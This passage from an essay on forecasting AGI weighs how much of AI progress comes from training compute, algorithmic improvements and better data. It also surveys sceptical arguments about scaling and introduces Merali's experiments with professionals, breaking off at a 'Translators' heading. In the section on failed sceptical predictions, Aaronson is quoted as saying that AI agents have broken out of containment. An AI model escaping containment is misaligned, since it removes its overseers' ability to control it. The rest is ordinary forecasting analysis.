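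That is a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the panel does, but it doesn't justify replacing 2050 with a date extrapolated from a software trend. The panel's definition uses a version of the broadest meaning of "match", so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI matches human workers, and AI must also meet a cost limit. Compute forecasts are little help here because they don't separately estimate when AI will match workers in the hardest occupation. Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed to train one very capable model, and Aschenbrenner places AI on a single scale of general ability.

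## The case that algorithms and data deserve as much credit

The largest error in Cotra's forecast came from software, which improved several times faster than she had assumed. But nobody can observe software progress directly. Outsiders look up a model's test scores, estimate its training compute, and credit better methods and data with any improvement the compute doesn't explain. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates of software progress in pre-training. Including error bars, they range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

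### How researchers measure software progress

The simpler method is to pick a score, find models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how quickly the requirement fell. This needs little mathematics, but few models with known compute reach any given score, and the choice of score can change the answer enormously. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried several accuracy levels for image classifiers and found that the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, or about 3× a year, and every 0.67 months at 88%, or about 250,000× a year. Ho gives an example from language models that implies an even less plausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×,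 in a year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all of them tested on Wikipedia articles or an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and replaced the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, with "effective" versions that grow with the date:

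N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which better software makes each parameter and each token more effective. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute from software. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 3× a year.

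Both methods work poorly when compute and time rise together, because the record of leading models then fits very different rates of software progress equally well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the best score rises by 10 points a year while training compute quadruples. If quadrupling compute adds 5 points, software adds the other 5, as much as another quadrupling would, so software progresses at 4× a year. If quadrupling compute adds 8 points, software adds only 2 and progresses at 1.4× a year. If it adds 2.5 points, software adds 7.5 and progresses at 64× a year.

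Models off the trend can help separate the effects of compute from those of better methods, especially small recent models that match large older ones. But these small models differ from leading models in other ways, and developers often train them on the output of larger models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute grew as methods improved in their data, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. Their rate also implies a 22,000× efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023, but they never observed a gain that large.

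Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a further problem. The fit assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In fact, some are ahead, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If those with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data and underestimates the rate of software progress. If better methods lead developers to use less data, the fit overestimates that rate.

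Whitfill suspects the second. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for training data, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. A lower exponent means it takes more data to match a year of better software, which raises the estimate of software progress. The ratio of the exponents suggests that the estimated exponential growth rate is about nine times too high. If the same error affected the whole estimate, 3× a year would become about 1.13×.

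Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, a moderate correlation between data and software quality caused a true rate of 45% a year to be estimated as either 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the correlation was positive or negative. The size of the error depends on how much one assumes developers differ. Still, Anson Ho, the lead author of the original paper, describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

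### The estimates and the division of credit

More recent estimates are mostly higher than 3×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper led by Ho, puts many benchmarks on a common scale. Its main method gives about 6× a year, but relies on an assumption about how much extra compute improves capability, which is based on only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. The paper also compares individual models with earlier ones that needed more compute to perform as well. These comparisons gave a median of about 10×, with single cases ranging from 2× to 400×.

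The highest prominent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published in December 2025. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. His overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

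The rate varies widely between individual trend lines. It is 8.6× a year at a score of 20, based on eight models, about 30,000× at 45, and 2.1× at 50, based on two models. A commenter argued that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B and still got 16× and 44×. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because its results were so scattered.

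Scher also says that he measured catching up, meaning how little training compute others need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can train on the leader's output and knows that the goal is attainable. Later models may also do better because their developers aimed at the benchmarks, or because they spend more inference compute on each answer, which his method doesn't account for. The 16–60× estimate is therefore useful for predicting how soon models trained with less compute will match today's best, but it is a poor guide to how quickly software improves the best models.

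A comparison at equal compute avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad academic exam. Anson Ho reports an estimate, based on other GPT models, that getting the same improvement from extra compute would have required training compute to grow 2× to 5× a year. This is one pair of models on one exam, and OpenAI may have used a larger model to help train the small one, but the comparison doesn't require guessing how much of the gain came from extra training compute.

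*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all about 3× or 4× a year. One is the 2024 statistical fit. The other two add less support than their agreement suggests, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other is based on the falling price of running finished models, which is a different quantity from training efficiency.

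Ho's own best guess, including later training stages, is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the guess might change from day to day. Little information about compute for these later stages is public, so he has to estimate their contribution without a measured trend.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress multiplies effective compute by a further factor of s a year, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is log 4 / (log 4 + log s). Taking logarithms makes the two shares add up to 100%. Compute's share is 56% if s = 3 (0.602 / 1.079) and 38% if s = 10 (0.602 / 1.602).

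| Estimate | What it covers | Software progress a year | Range | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, after a later update) | 56% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× (95%) | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3 | One pair of models | 2–5× | | 46–67% |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 38% |
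| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) | Not comparable |

Ho's interval alone allows compute's share to be anywhere from 26% to 67%, so "as much credit" fairly describes the middle of the evidence. Ali Merali's experiments with professional workers, a different kind of evidence, also split the credit 56/44. If compute grows fivefold, Epoch AI's central estimate, the two main figures rise to 59% and 41%.

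The split matters for the strict reading of "compute alone", which holds software fixed. If compute grows fourfold a year, that growth alone takes five years to raise effective compute a thousandfold. Adding software progress of 3× a year shortens this to 2.8 years, and 10× shortens it to 1.9. A strict forecast could therefore be right about how much effective compute is required but overestimate the time needed to reach it by a factor of two or three.

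Estimates for earlier years give compute a larger lead. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, compared with the 22,000× gain from software, so compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth on a log scale. They also calculated how much each factor lowered the predicted loss, averaging over the possible orders of adding the factors. On that measure, compute and the data that went with it accounted for 60–95% of the improvement. These figures leave out reasoning models and most other later-stage training that has driven recent progress.

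### Innovations that work better at scale

If software efficiency grew 10× a year, it rose about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models are not that different in their engineering.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of such gains. They took a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the way the network represents word order. Most of the modern versions saved less than half the compute.

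The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the modern model measured only 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76×, still a factor of 290 short of the 22,000× they were trying to explain.

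They looked for the rest in the Transformer's predecessor, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

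LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The Transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. At the two loss levels the team compared directly, the advantage was 7.9× and 29×. Removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent, which suggests that those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

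The correction of Kaplan's advice on model size also becomes more valuable with scale, because a developer who follows the old advice wastes a growing share of a growing budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, it comes to 3.7×. (They used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, so the exact number is doubtful.)

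At that scale, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes 352×, the corrected advice 3.7× and everything else about 2.6×. Multiplied together, these give roughly 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two, which are the scale-dependent innovations, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930× and a share close to 90%.

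The total is much less certain than the share that came from scale-dependent innovations. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though scale-dependent innovations still supplied most of it. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight ageing graphics chips, and repeating them with a thousand times as much compute would be a much better test.

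The paper may even understate its case on one point, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both are well above 2×.

### Why this returns some credit to compute

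Dividing the credit by logarithms assumes that software would have improved just as much if compute had stood still. The usual model, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets it out, is

K = A × T

where K is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers calculate A as K / T, in the same way that economists treat growth they can't trace to labour or capital as productivity. The paper contrasts this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

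K = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A stays larger than T, so that K = T². If compute quadruples, capability grows 16-fold. The usual calculation would give 4× from compute and 4× from software, even though algorithms had not improved. If compute had not grown, capability would not have grown either.

The truth is somewhere between the two. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months.

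These figures allow a second, rough division of the credit. With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency doubling every 7 months, compute directly accounts for 54% of the growth. Only about 25% of the growth would have happened if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The remaining 21% required both better methods and more compute, so it can't be credited to either alone. The 25% comes mostly from one invention, the Transformer, so it is weak evidence for a steady yearly rate of improvement.

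This helps the predictor reading, on which compute forecasts ability because the other inputs grow with it. If much of the gain from software depends on larger training runs, the correlation has a cause and should be more likely to last than a coincidence. This also gives the root-cause reading a little support, because a method whose advantage appears only in large runs is easy to miss in small ones. Other ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, a problem for which Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI.

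Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant 2× advantage, so their rate of progress is zero. The scaling curve of a current Transformer already includes the benefit of switching from LSTMs. Anyone who extends that curve and then adds the historical 3× a year may be counting part of that benefit again.

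Tom Davidson, who updated Cotra's model in 2023, thinks this kind of error is small in the figures that AI companies use. His paper *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates the error with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 scaling curve implies that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of 3.3×. To measure the gain without extra compute, the company should train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain is 2.5×.

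The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It grew far more in the decade between LSTMs and today's Transformers, so the distortion there is large. Davidson's point is good, and it makes the recent rumours of 10× a year harder to dismiss as a by-product of scaling. But he is guessing at how companies do the calculation. The gap in his own example also becomes large over time, since 3.3× a year compounds to about 400× in five years and 2.5× to about 100×. Companies could resolve the uncertainty by publishing both figures, as he asks.

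### Better data

Capabilities kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain this, and he thinks better data is a likelier cause.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) is the best-known argument for this view. Drawing on his experience in the field, Millidge compares Qwen3, a family of Chinese models from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. By his account, Llama 2 learned mostly from barely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't cover that knowledge.

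He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to produce training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He believes most of it came from large AI developers. The money buys questions and worked answers from doctors and people with PhDs, as well as replicas of websites and software in which a model can practise tasks.

Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. His comparison also doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's datasets were bigger as well as better, so some of its advantage came from additional compute. He proposes a clean test that would combine training methods from 2022 and 2025 with data from each year while keeping compute fixed.

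Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They trained models with different combinations of seven published training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then measured their performance on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

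The two gains don't multiply. Using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× would give 44×. Patel and Han found that the effects of data and recipes on test scores are mostly independent and add up, but this doesn't hold for savings in compute. Their yearly figure is also well below the usual 3×. They suggest that their models were too small to benefit from some innovations, many of which exist to make large training runs possible. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as their largest runs.

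The benefits of better data may also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments with ample compute and limited text. Filters that keep only high-quality pages helped small models, but with enough compute, models trained on the full, unfiltered collection did best. Patel and Han's data gains came mainly from better selection of web pages, so they may shrink at the scale of leading models, a point Patel and Han also make. Selection is also limited because the web is finite.

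Neither experiment tested synthetic data or material written by experts, which are central to Millidge's argument. Ho considers the strongest part of the case to be synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But the 3% leaves out the teacher's own training, which the small model depended on. Similarly, when a developer uses a large model to write training data for the next one, the gain is usually counted as an improvement in data without including the compute used to produce it, so some of what looks like progress in data is due to compute.

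Data made by experts is harder to credit to compute, and it bears most directly on professional work. Millidge guesses that spending on it has grown about as fast as spending on compute, from a much lower base. If so, compute could predict progress for a while even though human expertise was causing much of it. But expert data improves the skills that somebody has paid to cover. Millidge moved his own AGI forecast slightly later because developers seemed to need so much of this data, which he took as a sign that their models still lacked some basic ability to learn. On his view, a forecast for accountants would depend on how many accounting tasks developers had bought or built, which total training compute would not show.

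## The case that scaling will not produce a full professional

Millidge's doubt about how well models learn is part of a wider case against scaling. Most people who make that case today expect larger models to keep improving at many things and still lack something a professional needs, though they disagree about what.

### From predicting text to doing a job

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) split the scaling hypothesis into two versions. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of training compute, and the strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. (Gwern used the same labels for a different distinction.) Researchers can test the weak version by training a larger model and measuring its loss. But loss matters to forecasts about professional work only if it is connected to ability, so those forecasts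 need something like the strong version. That version is very hard to refute because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if a new model can't do a lawyer's job, its supporters can still expect a later one to do it.

An idea close to Gwern's connects the two versions. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it the compression hypothesis, and it holds that to predict unseen text well, a model has to learn something about the world that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this idea in 2023, and some evidence supports it. For example, language models can form an internal map of the board in the game Othello, and the map affects the moves they choose. This is still far from showing that they can form a similar map of something as complex as a client's business.

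Sudden jumps in ability are weaker evidence than they seem. As with Chinchilla's ten-token answers, a small improvement per token can greatly raise the chance of a perfect answer, so an evaluator who counts only perfect answers may see an ability appear suddenly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an analysis of arithmetic tests in which such jumps disappeared when nearly correct answers received credit. This helps forecasters a little, since steady improvement is easier to extrapolate.

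A bigger problem is that IQ tests may not measure general reasoning ability in language models. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, so a person's IQ score helps predict how they will do on other tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no reason to assume the same of language models, and they consider the IQ scores journalists reported for GPT-4 and Claude 3 effectively meaningless.

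By November 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had a related worry. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, partly because developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks based on the tests they want the models to pass. That could explain why a model with excellent scores fixes one bug by adding a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

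If he is right, performance should drop sharply on work unlike the training tasks, and economic effects should lag far behind test results. So far they have lagged, but slow adoption by companies would have the same effect.

Forecasters can answer the charge of vagueness by naming an ability and a date. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was specific enough that it could be proved wrong, but she based it on neither loss nor compute. On the strict reading of "compute alone", forecasters still have not shown how lower loss leads to a particular ability. This objection is weaker on the predictor reading, which requires only that compute and ability keep rising together. Employers don't need a theory of machine cognition if the work gets done, and the practical difficulty is knowing whether test tasks resemble the job.

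Some critics argue that scaling can't remove certain failings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives five such failings, including hallucination and the degradation of reasoning, from computability theory, information theory and learning theory. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that models' knowledge did not improve with scale in the way their procedural skills did, and suggests that some abilities may never emerge in a given type of architecture. But a proof that errors can't reach zero doesn't show that they must stay above a professional's error rate, and a model that lacks knowledge can look things up, as professionals do.

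### Why each gain costs more

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that scaling has improved AI, but very inefficiently. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* illustrates this with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, an early reasoning model. Accuracy on a maths competition rises in a straight line as compute increases, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If, to use made-up numbers, five more points of accuracy took 3 times the compute, ten points would take 9 times and twenty would take 81 times.

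Reinforcement learning seems to scale even worse. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. At fivefold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years. Developers achieved such increases quickly only because they started from almost nothing. Ord expects most further gains of this kind to come from models that write out more reasoning for every task. This makes them more expensive to use, so companies are less likely to choose AI over human programmers.

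Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that, judging by posts on Twitter, developers were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. If so, the gains that took little extra compute should have been nearly over by the end of 2025. Yet *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes much faster progress in some areas of software engineering than its author had expected. Ord could still be right, since the models may be using more inference compute. A fair test would check whether newer models still do better with the same inference compute per task.

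Diminishing returns also don't mean that progress will stop. If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, and compute quintuples every year, the score rises by the same amount every year. Progress slows when compute grows more slowly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) emphasizes that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, but he still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. Ord's argument gives good reason to expect slower progress once budgets level off, but it can't show that they will level off before AI matches a professional, because nobody knows which point on the curve corresponds to professional ability.

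### Learning on the job

A new employee may take months to become useful, and during that time learns things nobody wrote down. Today's language models mostly don't learn this way. Their parameters stay fixed after training, so they start each new assignment with whatever instructions and notes somebody gives them.

Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that the field was now back to research, "just with big computers". He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought models "generalize dramatically worse than people", who learn even mathematics and coding from far fewer examples. Evolution can't have prepared people specifically for either subject, so he suspected that they simply have a better learning method. His target was something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows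 little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

Sutskever also said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Journalists took this to mean that scaling was over, and he corrected them within days. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

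Rich Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* is the classic argument for methods that exploit compute, agrees that something is missing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The world is far more complicated than any agent, he argues, so an agent has to keep updating its picture of it, and he wants agents to learn from their own experience instead of from human data. There is no contradiction with the essay, which favoured general methods of learning and never promised that this particular one would be enough. (Sutton and Sutskever both run companies founded on the idea that everyone else has missed something. The leaders of larger AI companies have the opposite incentive.)

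Others in the field think the gap may close soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Dwarkesh Patel, who called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who saw early evidence of a way forward. Good notes might also largely substitute for continual learning. In 2025 Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that hardly anyone had given a model all the relevant context of their work. He estimated that his newsletter's archive came to 500,000 tokens, which an existing model could read at once, though he hadn't tried it.

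Scaling helps models learn knowledge that exists in writing, but much professional skill is tacit, meaning that experts use it without being able to explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers a partial answer. Its experiments used language models to infer tacit knowledge from what experts did and pass it on to novices. To do the same, a firm would need records of its experts' decisions and the circumstances in which they made them. Few firms have such records of how a partner handles a nervous client, although many have them for insurance claims.

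Suppose, though, that a new method really is necessary. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that this need not delay AI much. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a thing that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The usual formula is

P(wait longer than t years) = a / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last breakthrough of the same size. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Scaling could then resume at once, since the data centres already exist. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, by contrast, went on scaling up.

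The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years, which Astral Codex Ten doesn't mention. The growing number of researchers should shorten the wait, but needing two inventions would lengthen it. A new method might not run well on existing chips, or might need a kind of experience that developers can't collect quickly.

If the sceptics are right about learning, the strict reading fails, because it holds methods fixed. The predictor reading holds only if new methods keep arriving about as regularly as they have so far. Sutskever also disputes part of the root-cause reading. He notes that AlexNet needed two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, so the largest computers may not be necessary for finding the next idea. Dwarkesh Patel replied that researchers adopted the transformer widely because it kept working at larger scales,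 and Sutskever agreed. Compute may therefore matter more for testing ideas than for coming up with them.

### Judgement when feedback is slow

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands of steps and submits an answer before it learns anything. The answer then gets a score, which the training algorithm applies to every step. A program that plays chess against itself can finish enormous numbers of games in a day, but an adviser on company mergers may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and more compute does not shorten that wait. Cotra's long-horizon anchor accounts for slow feedback by budgeting for more compute, but a sceptic would say that training also needs time for real outcomes to arrive.

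People manage without immediate results because they have a sense of how things are going. Researchers call this kind of estimate a value function. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks emotions may serve a similar purpose in people, and described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate and good at puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. But he also told Dwarkesh Patel that anything a model can learn with a value function it can learn without one, only more slowly. Where a model can practice in simulation, more compute can therefore make up for the lack of a value function. Developers can also pay experts to judge drafts immediately, although the model then learns what the experts approve of, which may differ from what works.

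*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) agrees with researchers at the leading companies that models will be "superhuman distributed GPU engineers in a few years". Training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so agents can keep improving them. Lambert also finds it reasonable that AI will automate pre-training research within two or three years, at least on architecture and data selection for today's kind of model. But he doesn't think this will make the models dramatically different in nature, and he thinks economically valuable superhuman ability may not extend beyond maths and coding.

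His view implies a lasting gap between work that a computer can check and work that it can't. Redwood Research's description fits so far, because it concerns large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The gap could narrow if developers buy better training tasks. Lambert reports that many researchers consider much of what developers buy now "frankly crap", and that the faults are clearly fixable. His bar is also high, since a model could fall well short of general superintelligence and still do an average accountant's job.

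### The work that stays human

Even very capable AI speeds up only the part of a job that people let it do. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about parallel processors in 1967, and the formula now carries his name:

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

S is the speed-up of the whole job, f is the share of the original time that nothing can shorten, and s is the speed-up of everything else. Take a consultant who works 40 hours a week and spends four of them in meetings that clients insist on having with a person. If AI makes the other 36 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 3.6 hours and the whole week's work takes 7.6, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the four hours of meetings would remain, so the whole job can get at most ten times faster.

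| Share that can't be sped up | Rest goes 3× faster | Rest goes 10× faster | Rest goes 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7× | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 10% | 2.5× | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 25% | 2.0× | 3.1× | 3.9× | 4× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

More compute can raise s, but the limit depends on f, and laws, clients and habits help determine f. If this argument is right, uplift will flatten as models improve, and people will spend more and more of their time on the remaining work.

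The weak point is f, because a record of how consultants spend their week measures how long meetings take now, which may be much longer than they need to. If clients accept a ten-minute call instead of an hour, that raises the limit without any better AI, and if they come to accept an AI in the meeting, there may be no limit left. Even a tenfold limit would not protect jobs, since a firm at that limit could produce the same amount with a tenth of the working hours.

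In mathematics, part of the work can remain with humans even where AI is very good. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that humans still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results.

### Sceptical predictions that have failed

In December 2025, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* compared a language model to a dog that can fetch the chalk, the blackboard and every physicist's papers but can't do the maths. Less than a year later, according to VentureBeat, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Retrieval doesn't explain this result, because no earlier proof existed.

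Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discusses ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved, including one he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He rejects the idea that models are good only at finding counterexamples. But in August he still thought they were not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics because, given their speed, they would otherwise have produced far more results.

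The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled in Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall" was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The title was wrong as a forecast of a wall, but the claim about AGI is still open. So is his view, reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), that language models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised. After OpenAI released another large set of results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might work only in a field where answers can be checked, "with no generality whatsoever". He had a point that outsiders couldn't tell which, since OpenAI had disclosed neither the failure rate nor the training method.

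The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has lost patience with this sort of argument. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the Clay Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. Both have happened, and he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which critics deny ever doubting the latest feat and pick a new one to doubt.

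That is a fair description of anyone who said machines could never do real mathematics and now says that mathematics doesn't count. It is less fair to Lambert, because he expects superhuman results in mathematics and coding but doubts them elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also made a prediction that could still prove wrong. He thinks agents that work like an employee or an intern will take about a decade (Willison, 2025). Both his date and Sutskever's claim that something important is missing would be wrong if a model built with today's methods were put to work at a firm next year and learned an unfamiliar job from ordinary supervision in six months, as a good recruit does.

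## What experiments show about compute and professional output

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, ran two randomised experiments to measure how much a better model helps professionals, which tests of a model working alone can't show. In each experiment, he randomly assigned professionals one of thirteen language models with different amounts of training compute, or no AI at all. Differences in output therefore can't come from better workers choosing better models. But the models differed in more than compute, since the larger ones also tended to be newer.

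### Translators

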